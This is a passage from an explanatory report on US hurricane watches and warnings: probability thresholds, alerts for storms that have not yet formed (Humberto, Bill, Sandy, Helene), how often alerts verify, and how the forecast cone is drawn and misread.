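| 72–84 | 17.5% | 7% |
| 84–96 | 15% | 6% |
| 96–108 | 12.5% | 5% |
| 108–120 | 10% | 4% |

A 10% chance of hurricane winds would be well below the threshold for tonight but more than double the threshold for the end of the fifth day. Local offices have used such thresholds, which don't trigger watches or warnings, to decide when a written forecast should mention that tropical storm or hurricane conditions might occur, even if the single most likely forecast doesn't include them.

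Santos and colleagues tested how well such thresholds separated the places that got the winds from the places that didn't. For each 12-hour period, they tried every threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point. One of their measures was the threat score:

threat score = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

A perfect set of forecasts would score 1. With the original errors, a 20% threshold gives 8 hits, 22 false alarms and 2 misses over the ten storms, for a score of 0.25. A 40% threshold also scores 0.25, because it gives half as many hits but far fewer false alarms. When the errors double, the 40% threshold scores zero, and 20% becomes the best choice with a score of 0.18.

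Their other method also gave credit for correctly leaving places out. Most of the coast is nowhere near any given hurricane, so the many easy correct answers outweighed the false alarms, and the method produced very low thresholds. Santos and colleagues therefore put more weight on the threat score. By that measure, the tropical storm thresholds that local offices had tried out from 2006 to 2008 were about right, but the hurricane thresholds for roughly the first two days were too low. Other coastal offices had already complained that the hurricane wording appeared too often.

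The threat score penalizes a miss and a false alarm equally, which is reasonable for a sentence in a local forecast. But a town that a hurricane hits without warning is much worse off than a town that boards up its windows for nothing, so it makes sense for watches and warnings to use lower thresholds than the ones that maximize the threat score. How much lower depends on the cost of acting compared with the loss it would prevent.

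### Issuing at 10% and dropping at 1%

In their 2008 paper, Mainelli and colleagues proposed a rule, based on the forecasters' habits, that would put a place under a hurricane alert when its chance of hurricane winds reached 10% and lift the alert when the chance fell below 1%. The rule would use the probability over the next 48 hours for a warning and over the next 72 hours for a watch. The first alert would also have to include at least a few of the fixed points NHC uses to mark out the coast, so that forecasters wouldn't alert a tiny stretch by itself.

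The gap between the 10% and 1% thresholds keeps alerts from switching on and off repeatedly. Suppose that a town's probability is 11%, 8%, 12%, 9% and 10% in five successive advisories, six hours apart. With a single threshold of 10%, the town would get a warning three times and lose it twice within 24 hours, and phones would presumably sound three times. Yet the danger would hardly have changed, and small shifts in the forecast track could easily cause swings of that size. With both thresholds, the first warning would stay in effect throughout.

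A thermostat works the same way. It switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, so the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping.

The drawback is that some towns stay under an alert after most of the danger has passed. A town where the chance has fallen to 3% would keep its warning, even though a neighbour where it has just risen to 3% wouldn't get one. But forecasters were already accepting this. Mainelli and colleagues found that the probabilities were much smaller when forecasters lowered alerts than when they issued them. The National Weather Service also requires forecasters to be highly certain before they downgrade a hurricane warning, which has much the same effect.

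Schumacher, DeMaria and colleagues (2010) extended the idea in *Objective tropical cyclone warning guidance using Monte Carlo wind speed probabilities*. Using alerts from 2004 to 2008, they found a strong statistical relationship between the probabilities and where forecasters had issued hurricane warnings, and similar relationships for the other wind alerts. Military forecasters in the western Pacific tested a version of the guidance for US bases in 2009 and liked it. The relationship can also be used to estimate how much less coast forecasters would warn unnecessarily if their forecast errors fell by a given amount.

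### The Wind Hazard Recommender

NHC began using a system of this kind, the Wind Hazard Recommender, in 2023, 15 years after the original proposal. It compares wind speed probabilities with a set of thresholds and recommends where to issue each type of watch and warning. It uses lower thresholds to recommend dropping an alert, and it accounts for alerts already in force. Camposano, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Guidance for Tropical Cyclone Inland Wind Watches and Warnings*, report that forecasters tested it in 2021 and 2022, then used it operationally in the eastern Pacific and experimentally in the Atlantic in the 2023 season.

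Berg says the thresholds "tend to be low" because of the consequences of a hurricane, but he doesn't give figures. The 10% and 1% in the 2008 proposal suggest roughly what "low" means, though the current thresholds may differ.

One benefit is consistency along the coast. If NHC and a local office judged the same uncertainty differently, they could put neighbouring counties under different alerts for no good reason. NHC now sends the recommendations to the local offices, so everyone starts from the same calculation.

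Forecasters still make the decision, because the probabilities leave things out. Past errors may be a poor guide when a storm is unusually hard to forecast or hasn't fully formed. A forecaster may also expect the next forecast to shift in a particular direction. Berg also lists the area's vulnerability, the time of day, the day of the week and holidays as considerations. For example, if a town's probability is just below the threshold at 5 pm on the Friday of a holiday weekend, a forecaster might reasonably issue the watch instead of waiting until 11 pm.

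### The model planned for 2028

The wind speed probability model is due for replacement. Hogsett and Santos describe the new model in *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*. It will still run 1,000 versions of each storm but will calculate winds on a grid with points 5 km apart instead of 50 km. It will cover gusts as well as sustained winds, and give the chance of major-hurricane winds. Officials will also be able to look up the wind speed that a storm has only a 10% chance of exceeding at a given place, which is a more direct way to decide how bad a storm to prepare for.

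The new model will also draw on ensembles and AI models to estimate how wrong the track and strength forecasts for each storm might be, whereas the present model relies mainly on NHC's errors over the past five years. If forecasters were unusually sure of a storm's track, they could alert a shorter stretch of coast without increasing the risk of a miss.

NHC planned to evaluate the new model internally in 2026, run a public experiment in 2027 and put it into operation in 2028. It also scheduled some improvements to the existing model for 2026. One was to use NHC's own forecasts of storm size, which should help with the very large hurricanes that the existing model has handled badly.

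NHC is also looking at probabilities for whole neighbourhoods, counties and states. In the ten-version example with the original errors, a county containing the middle three towns would have an 80% chance of hurricane winds somewhere inside it, even though no single town had more than a 40% chance. The county figure is closer to what a hurricane warning means, but the town figure is more useful to a household. Publishing both would probably clear up some of the confusion about what "expected" means.

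### How often the alerts are right

For years NHC closely measured the accuracy of its track and strength forecasts but published little about the accuracy of its alerts. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *NOAA Should Assess Opportunities to Improve Hurricane Forecasts and Warnings* (2025) examined NHC's statistics for 2019 to 2023, found no performance measures for watches and warnings, and recommended working out how best to check them. NHC's verification report for the 2025 season, by Cangialosi and colleagues, has a section on the subject.

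*Watch/Warning Verification for US-Landfalling Tropical Cyclones since 2017* (Crowe, Cangialosi and Bucci, 2024) had already begun to fill the gap. It compared coastal wind alerts with the conditions that followed for every tropical cyclone that made landfall in the United States or its territories from 2017 to 2023. An area counted as correctly warned if it got the conditions in the alert and as overwarned if it didn't. Accuracy was generally high.

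That sounds much better than the 20% and 25% for 2000–06, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Crowe and colleagues included tropical storm alerts, which are easier to get right because tropical-storm-force winds cover far more coast than hurricane winds. They also included only storms that made landfall, so a hurricane that turned away at the last moment and left hundreds of miles of coast under an unnecessary warning wouldn't appear in their results. And because their score only sorts alerted areas into correct and overwarned, it doesn't measure how often dangerous winds struck places that had no alert. The study is good evidence that alerts are usually justified when a storm comes ashore, but a household can't use it to estimate its own chance of getting the winds.

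The auditors also criticised NHC for leaving lead times unchanged since 2010. NHC officials replied that it wasn't clear whether users wanted earlier alerts, and that the greater uncertainty of earlier alerts could make them less useful for decisions. But emergency managers in two southeastern states told the auditors that the standard alerts generally came too late for evacuation decisions. Berg says NHC is now considering lead times that are longer or vary from storm to storm, as well as risk-based wording and criteria that include gusts.

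The auditors' main example of a failure that the usual statistics miss is Tropical Storm Imelda, which formed just off the Texas coast in September 2019. NHC's three forecasts for Imelda were more accurate than the five-year average by its normal measures. But NHC issued all three after Imelda had become a tropical cyclone, and its only tropical storm warning came 18 minutes before the first report of tropical storm conditions on the coast. Five people died, all from flooding, for which local offices had issued separate watches and warnings before landfall.

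## Issuing warnings before a storm has formed

Until 2017, a longstanding policy barred forecasters from issuing a tropical storm or hurricane watch or warning before a tropical cyclone existed, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 17-28* (2017). Since then, they have been allowed to issue one for a disturbance that threatens land. They didn't do this for Imelda, though the rules would have let them warn the Texas coast before it became a tropical cyclone.

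The policy of issuing alerts only after a storm had formed did little harm when storms formed far out at sea, because forecasters still had days to issue them. But a storm that formed 20 hours from the coast could never get a 36-hour warning, however well forecasters had predicted it.

### Humberto, Tomas and Bill

Hurricane Humberto formed about 120 miles south of Galveston, Texas, in September 2007 and struck the coast 22 hours later. The times below are from Blake (2007), *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Humberto*, converted to Texas time.

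| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 September, 10 pm | Almost all the thunderstorms around a weak low have died out |
| 12 September, 4 am | New thunderstorms persist and a tropical depression forms |
| 7 am | The depression becomes a tropical storm |
| 10 am | NHC issues its first forecast and a tropical storm warning |
| 11 pm | Humberto becomes a hurricane |
| 13 September, 12:15 am | NHC issues a hurricane warning |
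| 2 am | Landfall, with winds of about 92 mph |

People had about 16 hours' notice of a tropical storm and, in the middle of the night, less than two hours' notice of a hurricane. The policy was probably not the main problem, because forecasters would have had little reason to warn earlier even if they had been allowed to. NHC had mentioned the disturbance in its outlooks for four days but never explicitly raised the possibility of a tropical depression, and no reliable model predicted a hurricane.

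Tropical Storm Bill is a much better argument against the old policy. On 15 June 2015, the disturbance was crossing the Gulf towards Texas and already had tropical-storm-force winds, but reconnaissance aircraft found that its circulation was too broad and elongated to count as a tropical cyclone, according to the National Weather Service's *Tropical Storm Bill*. NHC started advisories and issued a tropical storm warning at 10 pm, once the circulation had tightened. Bill made landfall with winds of 60 mph at 11:45 the next morning, less than 14 hours after the warning.

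Hurricane Tomas caused similar trouble in the Caribbean in 2010. It formed southeast of the Windward Islands on the afternoon of Friday 29 October. Barbados, Saint Lucia and three neighbouring countries came under tropical storm warnings at 5 pm and hurricane warnings by 11 pm, according to CDEMA's *Situation Report #3 Hurricane Tomas* (2010), from the Caribbean's disaster management agency. The storm reached Barbados within a day of forming and went on to Saint Lucia, which declared a national disaster. A Barbados newspaper ran an editorial under the headline *Why were we caught unawares by Tomas?*

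Brown, then NHC's warning coordinator, used Humberto and Tomas to explain the problem in *Potential Tropical Cyclone Advisories*, a presentation about the 2017 change. The National Weather Service had discussed the change several times over the previous couple of decades. Before then, until a storm formed, the public had only NHC's general outlook, plots from individual weather models, and "invest" numbers, which are labels for disturbances forecasters want to study more closely. People sometimes took an invest number as a sign that a storm was likely, but the numbers don't indicate how likely a storm is to form.

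### Sandy's change of category

The same kind of rule also caused trouble late in a storm's life. As a hurricane moves north, it can become a post-tropical cyclone, which no longer has the structure of a tropical one but can have equally strong winds. In October 2012, NHC expected this to happen to Hurricane Sandy before it reached New Jersey. The rules at the time would have required hurricane warnings to end when Sandy became post-tropical, just as it was coming ashore, and local offices to replace them with other kinds of warning.

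NHC decided not to issue hurricane warnings north of North Carolina and left warnings there to local offices from the start. Chris Landsea, a senior NHC official, later said his colleagues had considered and ruled out three other options. The decision caused much confusion among the public and in government, according to an AccuWeather account in the Augusta Free Press.

Sandy came ashore near Atlantic City on 29 October as a post-tropical cyclone with winds of 70 knots, about 80 mph, according to NHC's report on the storm, *AL182012 Sandy*. The National Weather Service's *Hurricane/Post-Tropical Cyclone Sandy, October 22–29, 2012* (2013) notes that Sandy's tropical-storm-force winds stretched about 1,000 miles across that morning. Andrew Freedman of Climate Central pointed out that, by the government's account, hurricane-force winds reached the New York coast while Sandy was still a hurricane.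 A hurricane warning there would have been correct even under the old rules.

Before the 2013 season, the National Weather Service changed its rules to let forecasters issue hurricane and tropical storm alerts, or keep existing alerts in force, for post-tropical cyclones. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) can also continue its advisories when such a storm is still a significant threat and a handover to another office would disrupt the service too much, according to its *NHC Product Description 2023* (2023). It took another four years before forecasters could issue alerts for storms that had not yet formed.

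### The 2017 rule

Since about 15 May 2017, NHC has been able to issue alerts for a "potential tropical cyclone". Under the original rule, this was a disturbance that was not yet a tropical cyclone but threatened to bring tropical storm or hurricane conditions to land within 48 hours. A disturbance that threatens only ships doesn't qualify. Forecasters can still wait for the storm to form if they think that is wiser.

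Once forecasters use the option, NHC publishes everything it would for an existing storm, on the same schedule. This includes public advisories, a five-day forecast of track and strength, the forecast cone, wind speed probabilities and, where needed, storm surge products. The normal definitions of watches and warnings apply. The public advisory also gives the chance that the storm will form. NHC removes the disturbance's shaded area from its outlook map because people could confuse that area, which shows where a storm might form, with the forecast track.

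Potential tropical cyclones share one list of numbers with tropical depressions. If three systems have already needed advisories that season, the next threatening disturbance becomes Potential Tropical Cyclone Four. If it develops into a depression, it becomes Tropical Depression Four.

Advisories stop when forecasters cancel the watches and warnings, or when the threat to land has faded enough. Forecasters can keep issuing advisories if they are likely to need new watches or warnings within about 6 to 12 hours. Otherwise advisories can pause, for example after a disturbance has passed one group of islands and is still several days from the next. Once the disturbance becomes a tropical cyclone, the usual rules for ending advisories apply.

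The rule sets no minimum chance of formation. According to Brown, the considerations are the likely impacts, the need for watches or warnings, and avoiding a switch between tropical and non-tropical warnings partway through an event, which was the problem with Sandy.

An invented example shows why the threat to land is a better test than the chance of formation. Suppose a disturbance near the coast has a 60% chance of becoming a tropical cyclone. If it does, the coast has a 70% chance of tropical-storm-force winds. If it doesn't, the coast still has a 20% chance, because a disorganised system can be windy too. The overall chance is:

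0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

A second disturbance, in the middle of the Atlantic, might have a 90% chance of forming but no chance of reaching land within two days. A rule that required an 80% chance of formation would trigger an alert for the wrong disturbance.

### Forecasting formation

Brown said the change came when it did because forecasters had become much better at predicting when storms would form. NHC publishes an outlook on areas of disturbed weather every six hours. In August 2005, the outlook for the disturbance that became Hurricane Katrina was a paragraph of text with no percentages. It mentioned only that a tropical depression could form that day or the next. NHC added a map in 2007 and colour-coded chances of formation in 2008. It extended the forecasts from two days to five in 2013, and they now cover seven.

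Forecasters choose the percentages by judgement, in steps of 10. In 2017, Brown showed that these judgements were well calibrated two days ahead. When NHC gave a disturbance a 40% chance of becoming a storm within 48 hours, it did so about 43% of the time. The table compares Brown's results with more recent results from Cangialosi and colleagues. "Too low" means that storms formed more often than the forecasts implied.

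| Forecasts | Two days ahead | Five or seven days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's figures, 2017 | Very reliable | Good from 0 to 40%; too low from 50 to 70% (five days) |
| Atlantic, 2025 | Good; slightly too low from 70 to 90% | Too low from 10 to 30%; better above that (seven days) |
| Atlantic, 2023–25 | Good | Too low over most of the range (seven days) |
| Eastern Pacific, 2023–25 | Fairly good; slightly too low from 30 to 80% | Too low from 10 to 70% (seven days) |

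The two-day forecasts matter most for watches and warnings, and they have remained reliable. The probabilities in the seven-day forecasts are too low, so an emergency manager who sees a 30% chance of a storm forming within a week should assume the true chance is probably somewhat higher.

Forecasters also have to tell the disturbances that will develop from those that won't, and know roughly where storms will form, as well as being well calibrated. If half of all disturbances became tropical cyclones, a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone. In 2025, the areas NHC marked on its seven-day Atlantic maps contained the storm's point of formation 81% of the time. For the areas with the highest chances of formation, the figure was 99%.

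### The first uses

NHC first used the new rule on 18 June 2017, for a disturbance about 800 miles east of the Windward Islands. It was called Potential Tropical Cyclone Two because a subtropical depression had already taken the number One. It had winds of 35 mph but no closed centre, according to Weather Underground's *NHC Unveils New Product with Potential Tropical Cyclone in Atlantic* (2017). The government of Barbados issued a tropical storm warning for Barbados and for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, both of which Tomas had struck seven years earlier. The disturbance was moving at 23 mph and would have taken about 35 hours to cover the 800 miles at that speed, so the islands got close to a full 36-hour warning before it had become Tropical Storm Bret.

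On the same day, another disturbance in the northwestern Caribbean had a 70% chance of becoming a tropical cyclone within two days and a 90% chance within five. Despite these high chances, NHC did not start advisories that afternoon, because it did not expect the disturbance to affect the Gulf coast until later in the week. NHC started them the next day, and the disturbance became Tropical Storm Cindy.

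The first failure came that August. At 5 pm on the 27th, Potential Tropical Cyclone Ten was about 110 miles south of Charleston, South Carolina. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) put much of the Carolina coast under a tropical storm watch and forecast that the disturbance would become a tropical storm that night or the next day. NHC's *Potential Tropical Cyclone Ten Advisory Number 1* (2017) gave it a 70% chance of forming within two days, and the same chance within five. It never formed, which should happen three times in ten when a calibrated forecast gives a 70% chance.

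### How often the storms form and how much time people gain

NHC reviewed the rule in June 2023. Teban54 (2023), a user of the weather forum Storm2K, summarised the results in a thread titled *NHC article on evaluation of PTC designation*. Of the 30 potential tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific up to then, 27 had formed. The advisories gave people an average of 21 extra hours' notice of watches and warnings, and 36 extra hours for Hurricane Isaias in 2020.

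*Potential Tropical Cyclone Designation*, a training session for emergency managers by Reinhart and Garcia, gives more recent figures for the Atlantic. Of the 40 potential tropical cyclones there from 2017 to 2025, 90% became tropical cyclones. The other four match the record: Ten in 2017, Four in 2022, Twenty-Two in the National Hurricane Center's *2023 Tropical Cyclone Advisory Archive* and Eight in its *2024 Tropical Cyclone Advisory Archive*. Correct tropical storm warnings that the center issued before formation gave people an average of 18 more hours of lead time than they would otherwise have had.

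Eighteen extra hours would have raised the warning time for Bill from 14 hours to 32, close to the standard 36. Humberto's tropical storm warning would have come 34 hours ahead instead of 16, but only if forecasters had predicted the storm.

The times also varied widely around the average. According to one reply in the Storm2K thread, nine of the storms formed within six hours of the first advisory, so the early start gained little in those cases. In 2022, however, Tropical Storm Alex took 57 hours to form, and Bonnie took 88.

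Alex was still Potential Tropical Cyclone One when it crossed South Florida. It brought tropical-storm-force gusts and significant flooding to the Miami area, after floods had killed four people in Cuba. Under the old policy, NHC could not have issued a tropical storm warning for Florida, because Alex became a tropical storm only after it had moved back out to sea. About a quarter of the potential tropical cyclones in Reinhart and Garcia's count already had tropical-storm-force winds when NHC issued the first advisory.

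In practice, forecasters want a fairly high chance of formation before they start issuing advisories. According to Teban54's summary, every system up to 2023 had at least a 70% chance of forming within two days, and most had more than 80%. Reinhart and Garcia give 60% as typical, along with a significant risk to land and a feature that forecasters can track from one advisory to the next. Forecasters may have become a little more willing to start early, or the two sources may describe the same practice differently.

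### Helene

Helene was the rule's biggest test. When the National Hurricane Center (NHC) began advisories on 23 September 2024, Helene was still a disturbance called Potential Tropical Cyclone Nine, but NHC forecast that it would become a major hurricane. The *NHC Verification Report Preview* notes that NHC had never before made such a forecast for a system that was not yet a tropical cyclone. The disturbance became a hurricane 48 hours after the first advisory. It struck Florida's Big Bend, a thinly populated part of the Gulf coast, as a Category 4 on 26 September.

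The first alerts covered parts of Mexico and Cuba. Florida's hurricane, tropical storm and storm surge watches followed while Helene was still a potential tropical cyclone. Near the landfall point, the hurricane watch came 57 hours before tropical storm conditions began, nine hours more than the standard 48. Near Tampa Bay, the storm surge watch came 60 hours ahead, and Reinhart and Garcia credit it with prompting evacuations along Florida's west coast. Hillsborough County needs 24 hours to clear its Category 3 evacuation zones, so officials there had time to prepare, order the evacuation and let people get out.

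Helene still killed more than 150 people directly, most of them in North and South Carolina, according to a government summary in Space Coast Daily's *2024 Atlantic Hurricane Season Ends Today, Featured 18 Named Storms* (2024). It was the deadliest hurricane to affect the continental United States since Katrina. The worst flooding was in the southern Appalachians, hundreds of miles from the coastal watches. Forecasters had predicted extreme rainfall in western North Carolina more than 48 hours ahead, so a late forecast doesn't explain those deaths.

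### The extension to 72 hours

Until 2025, NHC could start advisories on a potential tropical cyclone only if land needed a watch or warning. In practice, an unformed storm usually had no official track forecast until about 48 hours before the winds arrived. Since 15 May 2025, the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 25-07* (2025) has let NHC start advisories up to 72 hours before it expects storm surge or tropical-storm-force winds on land, even if no land needs a watch or warning yet.

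This change lets forecasters publish a forecast before they issue an alert, while the lead times for watches and warnings stay the same. In the extra day before the watch, officials get a forecast track, a cone and wind speed probabilities, and the public carries on as normal.

The extra day matters because officials have to decide early. In the earlier South Carolina example, the governor signed the evacuation order 60 hours before the winds arrived. If that storm had not yet formed, the governor would probably have had to decide without an official track forecast under the 2017 rule, because NHC could not normally have published one until 12 hours later. With the extension, the governor could have received the first forecast 12 hours before signing and seen two updates to it by then.

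NHC plans to use the longer lead time when it is highly confident of a significant risk to land from wind and surge, according to its update for that season, National Hurricane Center (2025). Its director, Michael Brennan, told Bay News 9 (2025) that it would probably reserve the earliest advisories for more dangerous storms, such as Helene. He described the task as balancing earlier information against the greater uncertainty about a system that "hasn't really fully taken shape yet."

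### The risk of false alarms

Forecasts for storms that haven't formed yet are worse in some ways. A disturbance without a well-defined centre is hard to locate, and a new centre can form some distance from the old one. Reinhart and Garcia found that track errors for potential tropical cyclones are larger than NHC's average for the first three days. Strength forecasts are better than average for two days, mainly because the disturbances start out weak. From the third day onwards the strength forecasts are worse than average and tend to be too low, with a few extreme misses, including those for Maria in 2017 and Michael in 2018, which both became Category 5 hurricanes.

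When Brown presented the new rule in 2017, he expected the strength forecasts to be cautious. He also worried that false alarms could make watches and warnings less effective in the long run and damage trust in NHC's forecasts.

So far, failed formation has added few false alarms, with only four cases in nine Atlantic seasons. Most people who prepare for a hurricane that never reaches them were warned about a storm that formed but went somewhere else. If one in ten of the storms behind the 25% hit rate for hurricane warnings in 2000–06 had never formed, and everything else had stayed the same, the rate would have been between 22% and 23%. The larger track errors probably add more unnecessary alerts than failed formation does.

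The correct tropical storm warnings, however, gained 18 hours on average, half the standard lead time of a warning. That seems well worth one failed storm every two years. The figures don't measure how people reacted, so they can't settle Brown's worry about trust. But the 2025 extension should add less to that problem than issuing watches and warnings earlier would have. If a storm fails to form after a day of forecasts without an alert, nobody will have received a warning on their phone, and a governor who was waiting for the next update may not have ordered an evacuation.

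## How the forecast cone is built and how it is misread

Most people who follow a hurricane on a map look at the forecast cone, a white shape that starts at the storm and widens over the next five days to show where the storm's centre will probably go. The cone drew more than 70% of the page views on NHC's website while Hurricane Irma was approaching Miami in 2017 (Henson, 2026, *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*). Many viewers mistake it for a map of the danger, and some have thought they were safe because they lived outside it or away from its middle.

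### Drawing the cone

NHC builds the cone in three steps:

1. Forecasters mark where they expect the storm's centre to be 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead.
2. Around each point, they draw a circle just large enough to hold two-thirds of NHC's own track errors at that lead time over the past five years.
3. They join the outer edges of the circles into one shape and leave the circles themselves off the map.

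The 2026 radii, from the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, use errors from 2021 to 2025.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic radius (nautical miles) | Atlantic radius (ordinary miles) | Eastern and central Pacific radius (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 29 | 25 |
| 24 | 39 | 45 | 37 |
| 36 | 49 | 56 | 48 |
| 48 | 62 | 71 | 56 |
| 60 | 77 | 89 | 66 |
| 72 | 95 | 109 | 78 |
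| 96 | 134 | 154 | 106 |
| 120 | 200 | 230 | 138 |

Every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same set of circles, however hard its track is to forecast, so a storm's cone doesn't get wider when weather models produce widely different tracks. The cones still look different because a fast storm's circles lie far apart and make a long, thin shape, while a slow storm's circles overlap and make a fat one.

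NHC introduced the cone in 2002 and at first used the average error over ten years as the radius of each circle. It switched to the present method in 2007. The circles shrink as forecasts improve, and the five-day Atlantic radius fell from 220 nautical miles in 2024 to 200 in 2026.

The two-thirds probability applies to each circle separately. If the errors at the eight forecast times were independent, the chance of a storm staying inside all eight circles would be (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. The actual chance is much higher because errors tend to carry over from one forecast time to the next.

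A storm that runs early or late can also be outside its forecast circle but still inside the cone. Suppose a storm is forecast to move at 10 knots and is eight hours behind schedule after two days. It is 80 nautical miles from its forecast position, well outside the 62-mile circle, but it may be exactly on the forecast line. The whole five-day track stays inside the cone roughly 60–70% of the time, according to National Hurricane Center (2024). The Center gave the same range in 2008, but its 2026 definition has no figure for the whole track.

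### What the cone leaves out

The cone shows only where the centre of the storm is likely to go, not how far the winds will reach, how high the surge will be or how much rain will fall. Letters along the track mark how strong forecasters expect the storm to be, and coloured patches show only how far its winds reach now.

In the earlier South Carolina example, tropical-storm-force winds reached 120 miles ahead of the hurricane's centre. The cone for a day ahead extends only 45 miles to each side of the forecast track. If the winds reached equally far to each side, they would blow up to 75 miles beyond the cone's edge even with a perfect track forecast. As forecasts improve, the cone narrows but hurricanes stay the same size, so more of the damage falls outside it.

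### The edge as a safety line

Henson reports that in a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians, nearly half thought the cone contained every path the storm might take. The survey, led by Scotney Evans of the University of Miami, also found that better-educated people were sometimes more likely to misread parts of the map. NHC's Berg told Henson that people were surprised when hurricanes left the cone, though the cone's design means this happens often.

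People who know that the storm's centre can leave the cone may still expect the damage to stay inside it. *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) quotes a book meant to help boat owners prepare for hurricanes. The book said that the wide part of the cone was the area the whole storm would cover and that the narrow part had the strongest winds. A boat owner who believed this might leave a boat in a harbour just outside the cone.

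A town one mile inside the cone's edge has almost the same chance of a direct hit as a town one mile outside it, even though the map shows only the first town in the white area.

### Everywhere inside as equally threatened

The uniform white shading can also suggest that everyone inside the cone faces the same risk. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and spread equally in all directions, the storm's centre is three times as likely to end up at the middle of a circle as at any given spot on its edge. Using one colour inside the cone and another outside can therefore lead people to overestimate the chance of a hit in some places and underestimate it in others.

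The evidence for this misreading is mixed. *Final Literature Review Summary Report* (2019), written by the consulting firm ERG for the weather service's parent agency, describes interviews in which Miami residents said they would certainly be hit if they lived in the "cone of death". But in the experiments described below, people who saw a cone generally expected less damage, or weaker winds, farther from its middle.

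An obvious remedy is to blur the cone's edge or shade its middle more darkly. *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation* (Millet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) tested both. The researchers showed 43 university students forecasts for nine real storms, using the ordinary cone, a cone with blurred edges, and a cone with three shades of grey for the 33%, 50% and 67% areas. The students divided chips worth 100 points among eight directions around the storm to show how likely it was to move in each. The researchers compared their answers with those of three experienced meteorologists.

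The new designs didn't bring the students any closer to the experts, and eye tracking showed no change in what they looked at. This was a small study of students, but it gives little reason to expect better shading to help much.

### The centre line and Hurricane Charley

Before 2002, NHC typically drew the forecast as a single line. Henson explains in *Building a better hurricane 'cone of uncertainty'* that forecasters added the cone to show how uncertain the line was, and hoped it would also remind people that a hurricane's effects extend beyond the line. But they left the line on the map, and in 2004 many people in Florida paid more attention to it than to the cone.

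Hurricane Charley was the first of four hurricanes to strike the state within two months. Broad and colleagues give the sequence.

| Time | Forecast, alert or event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 11 August, 11 pm | Most of Florida's west coast is under a hurricane watch |
| Thursday, 5 am | The line passes over Tampa Bay, and stays there for the next 30 hours |
| Thursday, 5 pm | Hurricane warnings extend from the lower Keys to north of Tampa Bay |
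| Friday, 2 pm | The line shifts south to Charlotte County |
| Friday, 3:45 pm | Charley strikes Punta Gorda, in Charlotte County, with winds of 145 mph |

People who relied on the line at the center of the cone had less than two hours' notice. But Charlotte County had been under a hurricane warning for almost a day and inside the cone for four days, as NHC director Max Mayfield pointed out afterwards. He called the forecast very good.

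Government researchers later interviewed about 100 people around Punta Gorda and nearby Fort Myers. ERG reports that more than 90% said they had heard Charley would hit Tampa, and hadn't realised it could affect them until it was too late to prepare. In a larger survey, 53% of people in Tampa Bay's most exposed evacuation zones left, compared with 31% in similar zones further south. About half of the southern residents who stayed said they would have left if Charley had seemed to be heading directly for them.

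This is good evidence that people relied on the forecast track, but weaker evidence that the line on the map misled them. Many had *heard* that the storm was going to Tampa, and some television stations had told viewers to watch the line. A person could also understand that the track was uncertain and still decide that a likely hit on Tampa was no reason to leave Punta Gorda. Broad and colleagues do not claim that the map caused anyone to stay, and they note that official orders, housing, transport, pets and previous storms also affect whether people leave.

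The line became a public controversy. Mayfield joked that he should have the advice not to focus on the "skinny black line" engraved on his tombstone. Broad and colleagues found 101 articles about the cone in 14 Florida newspapers. Of these, 42% told readers not to focus on the line, and another 35% tried to explain it, mostly with little success.

The National Weather Service then asked the public to choose between three maps. Of the 962 people who replied, 540 preferred the existing map, 201 preferred a set of coloured circles, and 121 preferred the cone with dots but no line. The respondents were volunteers interested in hurricane forecasts, not a representative sample, and some misunderstood the maps. One complained that removing the line made no difference because they had mentally joined the dots.

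NHC kept the line but began offering a version of the cone graphic without it in 2007, and made that version the default on its website in 2009. Even so, a government review after Hurricane Matthew in 2016 found that the public and the weather service's partners were still focusing on the line.

Some evidence also favours keeping the line. ERG describes an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which people sat in a simulated living room and gathered news about an approaching hurricane from television, radio, newspapers, the internet and other people. Those who saw maps with the line prepared more than those who saw only the cone, even if they lived far from the predicted track. Perhaps the line makes a storm seem more real. Removing it could reduce preparation as well as false confidence.

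### The widening as a growing storm

The cone widens because forecasts further ahead are less accurate, but many people think it shows a storm getting bigger. Ruginski and colleagues tested this in 2016 with about 200 people. Each saw one of five displays:

- the standard cone with a centre line
- the cone without the line
- a cone that faded towards its edges
- the line alone
- a set of possible tracks

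In *Uncertainty Visualization by Representative Sampling from Prediction Ensembles* (Liu, Boone and colleagues, 2017), participants saw a hurricane forecast drawn as either a cone or a set of tracks. They estimated how much damage an oil platform would suffer at various distances from the forecast track, either 24 or 48 hours ahead. At 48 hours, peak estimates were much lower among those who saw the tracks than among those who saw a cone. About 70% of the people who saw any version of the cone said afterwards that the storm was getting larger, compared with 31% of those who saw the tracks.

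More damage could mean a bigger storm or a stronger one, so Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) asked about size and wind speed separately in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*. They analysed answers from 179 University of Utah students, who saw either a cone or a set of tracks. Each forecast began with a picture of the storm's present size or wind speed. The students had to assume that the storm would hit an oil rig marked on the map, and choose which of nine pictures showed its size or wind speed when it got there. Nothing on the map indicated any change, so the right answer was always the starting picture.

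| Result | Cone compared with tracks |
|---|---|
| Estimated size, at the centre of the forecast | 0.69 steps larger on the nine-step scale |
| Estimated wind speed, at the centre of the forecast | 0.85 steps higher on the nine-step scale |
| Said the display showed the storm growing | 70% with the cone, 39% with the tracks |
| Said the display showed forecasters becoming less certain | 39% with the cone, 53% with the tracks |

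Fewer than half of the students who saw the cone recognised that it widens because the forecast becomes less certain. Only 3% of the participants had been through a hurricane, so Floridians might do better, though the boat owners' book suggests that experience doesn't always help. Millet and colleagues cite other studies that found the same confusion between uncertainty and the storm's size, including one by Boone and colleagues in 2018.

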